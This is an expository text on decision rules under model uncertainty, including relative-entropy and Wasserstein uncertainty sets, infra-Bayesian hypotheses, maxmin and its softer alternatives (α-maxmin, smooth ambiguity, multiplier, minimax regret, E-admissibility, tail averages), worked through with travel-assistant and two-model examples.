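A common choice for $D$ is relative entropy, also called Kullback–Leibler divergence:

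$$R(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

This is the average evidence against $q$ per observation when $p$ is true. It isn't a distance in the ordinary sense, since swapping $p$ and $q$ can change its value.

One way to set the radius is to choose a confidence level. Suppose 90 of a travel assistant's last 100 taxis arrived on time. A standard 95% region contains every on-time probability for which the relative entropy of the observed frequency is at most 1.92 divided by the number of trips. Here it runs from about 0.83 to 0.95. If 360 of 400 had been on time, it would run from about 0.87 to 0.93. But the region accounts only for sampling error, and it assumes that the trips are independent and the road doesn't change. If roadworks begin tomorrow, a longer record of clear roads shrinks the region around an outdated estimate and makes the assistant more overconfident.

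The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent size the ball by asking which alternatives the data could not have ruled out. For a given radius, the builder finds the worst model in the ball. The builder then works out how often a likelihood-ratio test, which picks whichever of the two models made the data more probable, would pick the wrong one:

$$\text{detection-error probability} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[P(\text{picks worst} \mid \text{reference true}) + P(\text{picks reference} \mid \text{worst true})\big].$$

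An error rate near 1/2 means the data cannot distinguish the models, and a rate near 0 means the data distinguish them almost perfectly. The builder widens the ball until the error rate drops to a chosen level, such as 10%.

Suppose that in the reference model, taxi trip times are normally distributed with a mean of 40 minutes and a standard deviation of 10 minutes. If the worst model adds $\delta$ minutes to the mean, the detection-error probability after $n$ trips is $\Phi(-\delta\sqrt{n}/20)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At the 10% level, the worst model in the set can add 5.1 minutes after 25 trips and 2.6 minutes after 100.

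The method has helped economists interpret high estimates of investors' risk aversion. QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?* explains that one model of stock returns fitted the data only if investors had a risk-aversion coefficient of about 50 or 75, depending on how consumption grows. Robert Lucas objected that nobody finds such values in people's insurance or portfolio choices. Later economists reinterpreted most of the apparent risk aversion as doubt about the growth model. Both accounts imply the same preferences, so choices alone cannot show which is right. But economists can use a detection-error probability to judge whether that much doubt is reasonable given the length of the record.

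A relative-entropy ball excludes any model that gives positive probability to an event the reference model rules out, even if the two models are hard to tell apart from data. This matters a great deal for safety. Suppose the reference model gives a crash a probability of exactly zero, and an alternative gives it a probability of one in a thousand per trip. Under the alternative, 100 trips pass without a crash about 90% of the time, so the detection-error probability is about 0.45 and the data are nearly useless for telling the models apart. Yet the relative entropy of the alternative is infinite, because $q(x)$ is zero where $p(x)$ is not, so no ball of finite radius contains it.

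Wasserstein distance avoids this. It is the least average distance over which one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other:

$$W(p, q) = \min_{\gamma} E_{\gamma}[d(X, Y)],$$

where $\gamma$ ranges over joint distributions in which $X$ follows $p$ and $Y$ follows $q$. Moving a probability of 0.001 from a safe arrival to a crash costs 0.001 times the distance between those outcomes, so a ball of moderate size can include the alternative. But the builder has to say how far apart a safe arrival and a crash are, and no traffic data will supply that number.

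A very large radius is not a safe default for either measure. In *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification*, Hansen and Marinacci (2016) warn that allowing too many ways for a model to be wrong may leave little of value to say about the decision.

### Known constraints

Sometimes the builder has no good reference model but does know a few facts, such as an interval for a probability or the average of some quantity. The set then contains every distribution consistent with those facts:

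$$\mathcal{U} = \{\, p : E_p[\varphi_j(X)] \le c_j \ \text{ for } j = 1, \dots, m \,\}.$$

The builder can bound the expectation of each function $\varphi_j$. To bound the probability of an event, the builder sets $\varphi_j$ to 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the travel assistant knows only that a taxi's average delay is 10 minutes, and that the traveller misses the flight if the delay reaches 40. In the worst distribution, a quarter of taxis are exactly 40 minutes late and the rest are punctual. The taxi's worst-case value is therefore 0.75, and the assistant prefers a train that arrives in time with probability 0.90. If the assistant also knows that the standard deviation of the delay is 5 minutes, the probability of missing the flight is at most 25/(25 + 900), or 2.7%. The taxi's worst-case value rises to 0.973, so the assistant orders it, even though it still has no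 direct evidence about delays of 40 minutes.

This method lets the builder defend each constraint separately, but the constraints may be wrong or too loose to be much use. If the average delay is actually 12 minutes, the first lower bound should have been 0.70, not 0.75. A short record of journeys can easily miss the rare long delays that would raise the average.

*Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (Andrews, Li and Shang, 2026) describes a randomized trial run by two teams. The researcher trusts the first team but suspects that the second may have departed from the protocol. One possible set of models requires the first team's data to follow the researcher's model and leaves the second team's data unrestricted. This set treats careful work by the second team the same as wholesale fabrication, as Andrews and colleagues observe, but most people who distrust a colleague's data would still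 consider wholesale fabrication less plausible than careful work.

### Partial hypotheses and a prior over them

The world-models within an infra-Bayesian hypothesis $H_i$ share some regularity and may differ in everything else. The agent also has a prior over the hypotheses, and it uses the prior's weights $w_i$ to average a policy's worst-case values across them:

$$V(\pi) = \sum_i w_i \min_{\nu \in H_i} V_\nu^\pi.$$

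For example, an assistant might give weight 0.9 to the hypothesis that the motorway is clear, in which case a taxi arrives in time with probability between 0.95 and 0.99. It gives weight 0.1 to the hypothesis that there are roadworks, in which case the probability is between 0.50 and 0.70. If the assistant uses the lowest probability in each range, the taxi is worth 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.905, slightly more than the train's 0.90. If it had put all these models into one set and applied maxmin, the taxi would have been worth 0.50.

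The two levels are equivalent to plain maxmin over one set, which contains every blend that takes one model from each hypothesis and mixes them with weights $w_i$. The worst blend takes the worst model from each hypothesis, so the values are the same. The prior just removes the blends that put too much weight on roadworks.

A partial hypothesis can be very modest. In one class from *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), each hypothesis covers a single recommended action in each situation. It requires

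$$E_\mu[f(s') + r] \ge c,$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state, $f$ is a score for that state and $\mu$ is any distribution in the set. It places no limit on what might follow any other action. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) relates such hypotheses to work on prediction in which a hypothesis may answer "don't know" for some inputs. The learner still has to find out which set is right.

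#### The stroke in the next second

A common objection to worst-case reasoning is that some model always predicts disaster, which would make planning pointless. For example, you might have a stroke in the next few seconds whatever you do. Kosoy replies that an infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst only about matters it cannot learn. One of its hypotheses can put a low upper limit on the chance of a stroke, and the agent can learn that hypothesis and plan accordingly.

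The formula shows why the most extreme hypothesis, which allows anything at all to happen, does little harm. Every policy has the same worst case under it, the lowest possible utility, so the hypothesis adds the same constant to every policy's score and doesn't affect the choice. If the agent instead used a single maxmin set that included the models this hypothesis allows, every policy would score the lowest possible utility, and the agent would have no reason to prefer one policy over another.

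More specific fears do not cancel out. Suppose that under another hypothesis, going for a walk causes a stroke and staying at home is safe. If a safe walk is worth 1, staying at home 0.5 and a stroke 0, the agent stays at home once this hypothesis has more than half the weight. That seems reasonable, but it is ordinary Bayesian weighing, which works only if the prior was sensible. Learning helps with the stroke hypothesis because the agent has already survived a great many seconds. It helps much less with an action nobody has tried, unless some hypothesis links that action to familiar ones.

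#### Why not use complete hypotheses?

Kosoy argues for partial hypotheses on computational grounds. No real agent can run Solomonoff induction, an idealized Bayesian method that weights every computable hypothesis by its simplicity. A version with limited computing power would work if the universe were simple and took little computation to simulate, but Kosoy considers that false. The infra-Bayesian version needs only the weaker assumption that the universe has some simple, easily computed properties that an agent can exploit.

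Critics doubt that this saves as much as it appears to. A set that leaves a lot open gives weak guarantees, so an agent may need hypotheses almost as detailed as complete models to perform well. Whether they are right is partly an empirical question about which environments have regularities that are easy to describe and useful to the agent. The betting game with the predicting questioner had one, but a hospital or a power grid may not.

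The prior also needs justification. If an agent knows too little to assign probabilities to world-models, it is unclear why it should assign them to sets of world-models. Some defenders answer that one can start with a simplicity prior over complete hypotheses that take too much computation to use, then replace each with a set that contains it and takes less computation. Others treat the weights as a way to prioritize good performance under simple hypotheses. Infra-Bayesianism also allows a set of priors over the hypotheses, but then somebody has to choose that set.

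### Probabilities behind the boundary

Every method risks the same regress. The first method needs a posterior, and the second needs a confidence level or a tolerable error rate. Using constraints requires a judgement that they are likely enough to hold, and partial hypotheses usually come with a prior. If the builder has these probabilities, a Bayesian can reasonably ask why the agent shouldn't just use them to average over the models.

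The axioms for maxmin don't stop the regress. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the set in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem is purely subjective and has no formal connection to the information a person has. The paper's own theory takes the set of models as given, like a policy maker's list of climate models. *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* (Hansen and Sargent, 2022) separates ambiguity about the prior over a family of models from doubts about the models themselves. This distinction clarifies which judgments the builder still has to make.

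A better defence is that deciding which models to include can require less precision than averaging over them. If the catastrophe in the five-model example is worth −10,000, a Bayesian should take the bold action only when the fourth model's probability is below about 1 in 50,000. Few people could tell 1 in 20,000 from 1 in 100,000 for a model of an unfamiliar system. Someone building a maxmin agent only has to decide whether the model is plausible enough to include.

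That decision is less precise but no less important. Leaving the model out has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero, and including it makes the bold action unacceptable however unlikely the model is. A builder who relies on a threshold should therefore move it a little and check whether the action changes. If it does, as it did between 0.90 and 0.95, the choice of threshold effectively determines the action and needs a separate justification.

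### Graded boundaries

One way to make the boundary matter less is to let every distribution into the calculation, at a price that rises with its distance from the models the builder trusts. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues develop such a criterion. They call the trusted models "structured", meaning that the decision maker can defend them on scientific or other substantive grounds. All other distributions are unstructured, and serve only to represent ways in which the trusted models might be wrong. If $Q$ is the set of structured models, the most tractable version gives an action $f$ the value

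$$V(f) = \min_{p} \Big\{ E_p[u(f)] + \lambda \min_{q \in Q} R(p \,\|\, q) \Big\} = \min_{q \in Q} \Big\{ -\lambda \log E_q\big[e^{-u(f)/\lambda}\big] \Big\}.$$

$\lambda$ sets the penalty for departing from the trusted models in $Q$. When $\lambda$ is small, distributions far from those models can influence the choice. As $\lambda$ rises towards infinity, only the trusted models count and the criterion becomes maxmin over $Q$. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues therefore describe maxmin as neutral towards misspecification, since it accounts for uncertainty about which model in $Q$ is right but not for the possibility that $Q$ is incomplete.

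The travel assistant's two models both give the train a value of 0.90. Suppose the traveller could instead stay at an airport hotel, which guarantees catching the flight but costs enough to bring the utility down to 0.88. A maxmin assistant buys the train ticket. With $\lambda = 10$, the train is worth about 0.895 and the assistant still buys the ticket. With $\lambda = 1$, the train is worth only 0.84, and the assistant books the hotel to guard against the possibility that both models are wrong about the train.

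The graded criterion also comes with a better guarantee than a sharp set, whose floor disappears if the truth lies just outside it. With a price on relative entropy, the expected utility under any distribution $p$ is at least

$$V(f) - \lambda \min_{q \in Q} R(p \,\|\, q),$$

which is the utility version of a bound that Andrews and colleagues give for losses. If the train is really on time with probability 0.70, for example, the floor at $\lambda = 1$ is about 0.69. The blind spot remains, though. If every trusted model gives a crash zero probability, then a distribution that allows crashes has an infinite price and an empty guarantee.

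A Bayesian can reproduce part of this caution. When $Q$ contains one model, the formula ranks actions in the same order as a Bayesian who trusts that model and has utility $-e^{-u/\lambda}$, which is more risk-averse than $u$. Soares's advice to put caution into the utility function then produces the same choices. The choices can differ when $Q$ contains several models, because the criterion still uses the worst of them to score each action.

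The agent also doesn't have to take the worst structured model. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, distinguishes ambiguity, where the agent trusts that some model in the set is correct, from misspecification, where it does not. An agent can treat the two differently by guarding against errors in each structured model and then averaging across the models. In the airport example with $\lambda = 1$, the taxi's guarded value is 0.97 on a clear road and 0.48 with roadworks. Averaging these with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.92, which is higher than the train's 0.84, so the agent takes the taxi. If it uses the minimum, 0.48, it takes the train. *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) uses separate parameters for perceived ambiguity, the attitude to it and the fear of misspecification.

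Andrews and colleagues combine sharp and graded boundaries in a criterion that excludes some distributions outright and penalizes the rest according to their relative entropy. In their trial, the researcher can require the first team's data to follow the model and penalize departures from it in the second team's data, so that fabrication counts for less than a small lapse. When equations for expected values define the exclusions, the calculation reduces to a convex minimization with one extra variable for each equation.

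These methods sometimes make no difference. For large samples and squared-error loss, Andrews and colleagues find that the ordinary maximum-likelihood estimate is still optimal when the researcher fears misspecification but has no constraints to impose. The estimate needs adjusting if the researcher also trusts certain other features of the data, such as the variance of a sample average.

### When the truth is outside the set

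*Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani 2025) gives a simple example in which an agent learns to make a losing bet. A coin lands heads with probability 0.6, but the agent considers only two models, one with a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.4. On each flip it can bet on heads, bet on tails or stay out. A correct bet pays 1, a wrong one costs 1 and staying out pays nothing. The 0.4 model fits the data better, so a Bayesian agent eventually bets on tails every time and loses an average of 0.2 per flip.

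A maxmin agent that keeps the most probable models does no better in the long run. At first both models are in its set and each bet has a negative worst-case value, so it doesn't bet. But each flip multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.4 model by about 1.26 on average. With a threshold of 0.95, the 0.9 model typically drops out after a dozen or so flips. The agent then starts betting on tails, because genuine evidence has removed the model that kept it safe.

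Lanzani's remedy is to let the agent's distrust depend on how badly its best model fits. After each observation, the agent calculates the average log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much better an unrestricted distribution explains the data than any of its own models does. It then sets

$$\lambda = \frac{c}{\text{average log-likelihood ratio}},$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. (Lanzani writes the formula with the reciprocal of $\lambda$.) Poor fit lowers the price of departing from the models, and so makes the agent more cautious. It averages over its models and guards against errors in each.

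In the coin example, the average ratio settles at about 0.081. The bet on tails is no longer attractive when $\lambda$ is below about 2.47, so an agent with $c$ below 0.2 does not bet. If the coin does land heads with probability 0.4, the ratio approaches zero, the agent comes to trust its model, and it earns 0.2 per flip by betting on tails.

Lanzani proves that, under certain conditions, a suitable $c$ gives the agent nearly the payoff it could guarantee against every outcome, and nearly the best possible payoff when one of its models is close to correct. If the agent tolerates poor fit too readily, it can settle only on actions that a Bayesian with the wrong models could also settle on. If it reacts too strongly to poor fit, it can end up applying maxmin to every distribution that its models do not rule out. The right $c$ depends on the decision problem, so the builder still has to choose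 it.

An agent that adjusts how much it distrusts its models may also never settle on one policy. Lanzani applies the theory to a central bank whose models explain the results of a conservative policy well but those of an aggressive policy badly. Under the conservative policy, the bank grows more confident in its models until it tries the aggressive one. When the models explain those results badly, it returns to the conservative policy and the cycle repeats.

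The guarantee requires the same model to fit best whatever the agent does. This excludes problems in which an agent learns about an option only by taking it. However, Lanzani reports that sufficiently patient agents still get the near-optimal payoff in these problems when a model is close to correct.

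## Choosing how much weight the worst model gets

Given an uncertainty set, a maxmin agent ranks each action only by its value in the model where it does worst. Several rival rules give extra weight to the models where an action does badly but still count the others. They are easiest to compare on a small problem with two world models and three actions.

| Action | Value in model 1 | Value in model 2 | Worst-case value |
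|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | −40 | −40 |
| B | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A is a bold plan, B is a modest one and C is doing nothing. A maxmin agent chooses B. If $p$ is the probability of model 2, a Bayesian values A at $100 - 140p$ and B at $30 - 10p$, so it chooses A when $p$ is below 70/130, or about 0.54. At $p = 0.2$, the expected value of A is 72 and that of B is 28, so a maxmin agent gives up 44 units on average to avoid a possible loss of 40.

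### Mixing the worst case with the best

In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested averaging each action's worst and best values:

$$V(\pi) = \alpha \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{U}} V_\nu^\pi + (1-\alpha) \max_{\nu \in \mathcal{U}} V_\nu^\pi.$$

Economists call this α-maxmin. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives maxmin, and $\alpha = 0$ counts only the best case. In the example, A scores $100 - 140\alpha$ and B scores $30 - 10\alpha$, so the agent chooses A when $\alpha$ is below 0.54. This threshold matches the Bayesian one only because model 2 is the worse model for both actions. An action worth −40 in model 1 and 100 in model 2 would score the same as A at every $\alpha$, but a Bayesian who thought model 2 unlikely would much prefer A.

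The extra parameter allows some behaviour that maxmin can't. Hill notes that it allows people's tendency to prefer a known urn to an unknown one when there are two possible colours, but to lean towards the unknown urn when there are ten. Suppose the set includes every probability from 0 to 1 for each colour in the unknown urn. With $\alpha = 0.7$, a bet on one colour from that urn is worth 0.3 in both cases. That is less than the 0.5 from a known urn with two equally common colours, but more than the 0.1 from a known urn with ten.

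Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq (2020) show in *Objective rationality foundations for (dynamic) α-MEU* that choices alone cannot reveal $\alpha$ and the set separately, so a designer cannot determine $\alpha$ just from a human overseer's choices. In their example, an agent with $\alpha = 3/4$ who thinks the probability of an event lies between 1/6 and 5/6 makes exactly the same choices as a maxmin agent whose range is 1/3 to 2/3. For instance, both value a bet on the event at 1/3.

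The two agents diverge once they learn that the third of the three possible states has not occurred. If each updates every distribution in its set on this evidence, the agent with $\alpha = 3/4$ values the bet at about 0.44 and the maxmin agent values it at 0.50. A designer could therefore match all of an overseer's present choices and still get the later ones wrong. Frick and colleagues propose also finding out which comparisons the overseer considers uncontroversial, meaning that one option is better under every distribution in the set. Those comparisons identify the set, and the forced choices then identify $\alpha$.

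### Curving the average

Another approach keeps the Bayesian's weights but applies a concave function $\varphi$ to each model's value before averaging:

$$V(\pi) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\, \varphi\big(V_\nu^\pi\big).$$

This is the smooth ambiguity rule from *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity* (Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, working paper 2002, journal article 2005). Because $\varphi$ gets flatter as values rise, an improvement under a good model counts for less than an equal improvement under a bad one. If $\varphi$ is a straight line, the rule is ordinary Bayesian expected utility.

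A convenient curved choice is $\varphi(x) = -e^{-kx}$, where $k$ measures how averse the agent is to disagreement between models. Klibanoff and colleagues prove that, among concave curves, only this exponential form guarantees that adding the same utility to every outcome never changes the ranking. The scores are easier to read when converted back into the sure utility that the agent would find equally good:

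$$-\frac{1}{k}\log \sum_\nu w(\nu)\, e^{-kV_\nu^\pi}.$$

With a weight of 0.2 on model 2, the results are:

| Aversion $k$ | Sure utility equal to A | Sure utility equal to B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Bayesian) | 72.0 | 28.0 | A |
| 0.01 | 52.3 | 27.9 | A |
| 0.02 | 29.6 | 27.8 | A |
| 0.03 | 11.7 | 27.7 | B |
| 0.1 | −23.9 | 27.0 | B |
| Limit as $k \to \infty$ (maxmin) | −40.0 | 20.0 | B |

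The choice changes at about $k = 0.021$. B's value barely moves at first, because the two models nearly agree about it. Klibanoff and colleagues prove that the rule approaches maxmin as aversion grows without limit. In that limit, the minimum is taken over every model with positive weight, however small.

A more averse agent also stops choosing A at a lower probability of model 2. The threshold is 0.54 for a Bayesian agent, 0.11 when $k$ is 0.03, and about 1 in 1,100 when $k$ is 0.1.

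Klibanoff and colleagues defend their rule mainly by arguing that it separates information from attitude, which a maxmin set mixes together. Experts can supply the weights $w$, and whoever is responsible for the decision can supply $\varphi$. Hill agrees that the separation is clean, but reports the criticism that the strength of the evidence behind a probability affects choices only through $\varphi$, even though that strength is a matter of belief and $\varphi$ is supposed to represent a taste.

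### Ambiguity aversion and risk aversion

If caution amounts to a curved function, a designer could put the curve in the utility function, as Soares recommends, but the two approaches treat known odds differently.

Suppose A's outcome is certain under each model. Now add a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.8 and −40 with probability 0.2 under both models. Its expected value is 72, so a smooth agent with $k = 0.03$ values the gamble at 72 and prefers it to B, while valuing A at only 11.7. A Bayesian with the utility function $-e^{-0.03x}$ values both A and the gamble at 11.7 and prefers B to either.

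The difference between risk aversion and ambiguity aversion matters for any agent that also makes decisions with well-understood odds. An agent risk-averse enough to refuse a bold plan whose odds rest on weak evidence will also refuse a medical treatment with the same odds, even if decades of reliable data support them. An ambiguity-averse agent can be careful about the plan and still accept the treatment.

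Klibanoff and colleagues describe the difference with two utility functions, $u$ for gambles with known odds and $v$ for bets on which model is right. The curve $\varphi$ converts $u$ into $v$, and an agent is ambiguity-averse if $v$ is more concave than $u$. Someone who guesses that an expert is right with probability 0.2 may reasonably be more careful about relying on that guess than about entering a lottery with a known 0.2 probability of winning.

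Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, shows how to measure risk aversion and ambiguity aversion from simple choices. We can infer someone's risk aversion from the sum they would accept in place of a $100 bet on an urn known to be half red. We can then infer their ambiguity aversion from the sum they would accept for the same bet on an urn of unknown composition. If an overseer names $50 for the known urn and $45 for the unknown one, utility can be treated as linear over this range, and an exponential $\varphi$ has a $k$ of about 0.004 per dollar.

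If the values of A, B and C are in dollars, this overseer is close to a Bayesian and would choose A as long as the probability of model 2 was below 0.46. If the values are in thousands of dollars, an overseer with the same $k$ would reject A unless that probability was below roughly $10^{-122}$. So an exponential curve fitted to small bets acts like maxmin on large ones, which is unlikely to be what the overseer intended.

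A curve that implies less aversion as values rise is less extreme, but it makes choices depend on how well off the agent already is. In one of Klibanoff and colleagues' examples, where $\varphi$ is a logarithm, the agent prefers a known 18% chance of winning 1 to a chance that is equally likely to be 10% or 30%. Adding 50 to the expected utility of both options reverses its preference.

### Charging for implausible models

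Instead of curving the values, an agent can consider every distribution over its models and charge a price for the implausible ones:

$$V(\pi) = \min_{p} \Big\{ \sum_\nu p(\nu)\, V_\nu^\pi + c(p) \Big\}.$$

This is the variational rule from *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences* (Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini, 2006). It becomes maxmin if the penalty $c(p)$ is zero inside a credal set and infinite outside it, and Bayesian if the penalty is infinite for every distribution except one.

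Suppose that relying on model 1 carries no penalty, relying on model 2 carries a fixed penalty, and blends are penalized in proportion to the weight they give model 2. A's value is then the smaller of 100 and −40 plus the penalty, and the agent chooses A only if the penalty is above 70. The designer therefore has to state how implausible model 2 is in units of utility, which makes the choice depend on the stakes. If every other value in the problem were ten times as large and the penalty stayed at 71, the agent would no longer choose A. A maxmin agent's choice would not change, because multiplying all the values by ten leaves their order the same.

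Hansen and Sargent's multiplier rule sets the penalty at $c(p) = \lambda R(p \,\|\, w)$, the relative entropy from the agent's prior $w$ times a constant $\lambda$. The graded boundaries in the previous section applied the same penalty to outcomes within each trusted model. With $w$ putting 0.2 on model 2 and $\lambda$ at 33.3, the least favourable distribution for A raises the weight on model 2 to 0.94. A's expected value falls to −32.1 and the penalty adds back 43.8, for a total of 11.7. For B, the weight rises only to 0.25, because moving weight to model 2 would lower B's value very little.

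The smooth rule with $k = 0.03$ also gave 11.7 for A. The multiplier rule over models is the exponential smooth rule with $k = 1/\lambda$, so a designer can treat the parameter as a taste or as distrust of the prior. Strzalecki proves that no other penalty is equivalent to averaging a curved function under a single prior, and that no other curve is equivalent to a penalty. He also notes that the rule looks exactly like ordinary risk aversion if one observes only choices without known odds. Telling them apart requires a gamble with agreed odds, like the one with 0.8 and 0.2.

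Hill discusses a different way to make caution depend on the stakes. The agent has a series of nested sets of models and applies maxmin to a wider set when a decision matters more. It might consider only model 1 for a minor decision and choose A, but consider both models for a major one and choose B. The designer has to supply all the sets and a rule for matching them to decisions, but the sets can represent beliefs alone because the matching rule represents the agent's attitude to uncertainty.

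### Minimising regret

A maxmin agent pays no attention to what it misses in the good models. A minimax-regret agent does. An action's regret in a model is the gap between its value and that of the best available action in that model, and the agent makes its largest regret as small as possible:

$$\min_{\pi} \max_{\nu \in \mathcal{U}} \Big[ \max_{\pi'} V_\nu^{\pi'} - V_\nu^{\pi} \Big].$$

The best available values are 100 in model 1 and 20 in model 2. A's largest regret is therefore 60, in model 2. B's is 70 and C's is 100, both in model 1, so the agent chooses A.

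*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (Lim and Park, 2026) explains why regret makes no difference to a Bayesian. Under a single prior, the best achievable value is the same whichever action the agent takes, so subtracting it doesn't change how the actions rank. With several priors, the best achievable value differs between priors. A model in which every action does badly can dominate a maxmin agent's choice, but it produces little regret.

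An agent that minimizes its largest regret usually splits its effort or randomizes if it can. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) considers a planner who can give part of a population treatment A and the rest treatment B. The share that gets B is the most by which B could beat A, divided by the sum of that amount and the most by which A could beat B. Here that share is 60/(60 + 70), or 46%, which reduces the largest regret to about 32, whereas a maxmin planner would give everybody B.

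This split is optimal for a Bayesian who gives model 2 a probability of 0.54, because that Bayesian is indifferent between A and B. A maxmin agent behaves like a Bayesian who is certain of model 2. So minimax regret is much less pessimistic than maxmin on this problem, although it uses the same set of models and no weights.

Its main weakness is that adding an option nobody would choose can change the choice. If we add an action D, worth −100 in model 1 and 50 in model 2, the best value in model 2 becomes 50 and A's largest regret rises to 90. B's is still 70 and D's is 200, so the agent switches from A to B. In an example from *Choice Structures in Games* (2023), a regret minimiser is indifferent between three of its four actions, loses access to one of the three, and then strictly prefers one of the remaining two. No fixed ranking of actions can produce this pattern. Maxmin and the Bayesian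 rule avoid the problem because they score each action independently of the alternatives.

Critics have known of the problem since Savage's 1951 paper on minimax regret, according to *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022). The economist Jörg Stoye later found eight axioms that together imply the rule, but they need a weaker condition on irrelevant options. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) argues that the rule's dependence on irrelevant options is no reason to reject it. If the rule selects a single action, no other action does at least as well in every model and better in one. The economist Amartya Sen had also argued that such axioms cannot settle the matter without context.

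The defence works well for a planner with a fixed list of treatments, but it is less convincing for an AI agent that generates its own candidate plans or takes suggestions from other systems. One bad suggestion could change which of the good plans the agent adopts, so someone could get it to choose B just by offering it D.

### Ruling actions out without ranking the rest

Some rules use the set only to discard actions. Under maximality, the agent discards an action if some alternative has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set. Under E-admissibility, it keeps only the actions that are best under at least one of them:

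$$\pi \text{ is E-admissible if } \; \pi \in \arg\max_{\pi'} \sum_\nu p(\nu)\, V_\nu^{\pi'} \text{ for some } p \in \mathcal{U}.$$

The statistician Peter Walley defended maximality, and the philosopher Isaac Levi defended E-admissibility. In the example, B beats C in both models, so both rules discard C. A is best in model 1 and B is best in model 2, so both rules allow either A or B.

*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* gives a case in which the rules disagree. A coin lands heads with probability between 0.28 and 0.7. One option pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, another pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads, and a third pays 2.35 for certain. A maxmin agent takes the certain payment, because the option that pays 3 or 2 could average as little as 2.28. But under every probability in the range, one of the other options averages at least 2.4. The certain payment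 passes the maximality test and fails E-admissibility, so a maxmin agent that cannot randomize can choose an action that none of its distributions recommends. (If it can randomize, it can take the option that pays 3 or 2 with probability 0.8 and the other gamble with probability 0.2, which averages 2.4 however the coin lands.)

Maximality and E-admissibility can each leave more than one action, so the designer also has to give the agent a way to choose among those left, such as applying maxmin to them, or the agent may stall. In the coin problem, an agent that applied E-admissibility and then maxmin would take the option that pays 3 or 2. Even without a tiebreaker, the list of remaining actions is useful to an overseer. An overseer who sees "A or B" can tell that the better action depends on which model is right, but couldn't tell this from a maxmin agent's report of only "B".

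### Low percentiles and tail averages

A Bayesian can be cautious without a curve or a set by judging each action by the lower end of its distribution of values. Each model gives the action a value, and the posterior weights determine how likely each value is. The agent can then choose the action with the highest 5th percentile, say, or the highest average over the worst 5% of the distribution. In finance, this tail average is called conditional value at risk.

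If model 2 has a weight of 0.2, A's value is −40 at any percentile below the 20th and 100 at any percentile above it. An agent that uses the 10th percentile therefore chooses B, and one that uses the 25th chooses A. Like a threshold on posterior weights, a percentile ignores how bad the worst models are.

A tail average does respond to the size of the loss. For the worst fraction $\delta$ of the posterior, it equals

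$$\min_{p} \Big\{ \sum_\nu p(\nu)\, V_\nu^\pi \; : \; p(\nu) \le \frac{w(\nu)}{\delta} \text{ for every } \nu \Big\}.$$

This is maxmin over the credal set of all distributions that give each model at most $1/\delta$ times its posterior weight. With $\delta = 0.25$, the weight on model 2 can rise from 0.2 to 0.8. A is then worth −12 and B is worth 22, so the agent chooses B. With $\delta = 0.5$, the weight can rise only to 0.4. A is then worth 44 and B is worth 26, so the agent chooses A.

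### What the designer has to supply

The last column of this table uses a weight of 0.2 on model 2 wherever a rule needs weights. Where a rule has maxmin as a limit, the set of models it minimizes over in that limit includes every model with positive weight.

| Rule | Inputs | Special cases and limits | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian expected utility | Weights | None | A |
| Maxmin | Set | Bayesian if the set has one distribution | B |
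| α-maxmin | Set, $\alpha$ | Maxmin at $\alpha = 1$ | A if $\alpha$ is below 0.54 |
| Smooth ambiguity | Weights, $\varphi$ | Bayesian if $\varphi$ is straight; maxmin at infinite aversion | A if $k$ is below 0.021 |
| Variational | Price for each distribution | Bayesian and maxmin, depending on the prices | A if the flat fee is above 70 |
| Multiplier | Weights, $\lambda$ | Bayesian as $\lambda \to \infty$; maxmin as $\lambda \to 0$ | A if $\lambda$ is above 48 |
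| Minimax regret | Set, full list of options | Bayesian if the set has one distribution; maxmin if the best value is the same in every model | A |
| Maximality, E-admissibility | Set, tiebreaker | Bayesian if the set has one distribution | A or B |
| Percentile | Weights, percentile | Maxmin at the lowest percentile | A above the 20th percentile |
| Tail average | Weights, $\delta$ | Bayesian at $\delta = 1$; maxmin as $\delta \to 0$ | A if $\delta$ is above 0.37 |

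### Does a softer rule bring the probabilities back?

The argument for a softer rule is that it can keep most of maxmin's protection while being less fragile. A smooth agent with $k = 0.1$ chooses B unless model 2 has a probability below about 1 in 1,100. It also copes better than a maxmin agent with far-fetched models. Suppose somebody adds a third model with a weight of 0.001, in which B is worth −50 and A and C are worth 0. A maxmin agent switches to C and does nothing. A smooth agent with $k = 0.03$ still values B at 27.4 and chooses it.

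This advantage disappears when the stakes are high. If B is worth −5,000 in the third model, the exponential curve magnifies the loss so much that the smooth agent gives up B too and chooses A, which it still values at about 11.7. Giving up B is sensible if the third model describes a real danger, but if that model is fanciful, the agent has switched from the modest plan to the bold one because of it. The designer again has to decide which models to include.

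The smooth rule also needs a probability for each model, and the designer may have chosen maxmin to avoid assigning these. Suppose the evidence supports only a range for model 2's probability, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. With $k = 0.1$, the agent chooses A at the bottom of the range and B at the top. The designer could raise $k$ to 0.14, and the agent would then choose B throughout the range. But the designer would be using $k$ to make up for poor knowledge of one probability, and the agent would also apply the extra caution to decisions for which its probabilities were well founded.

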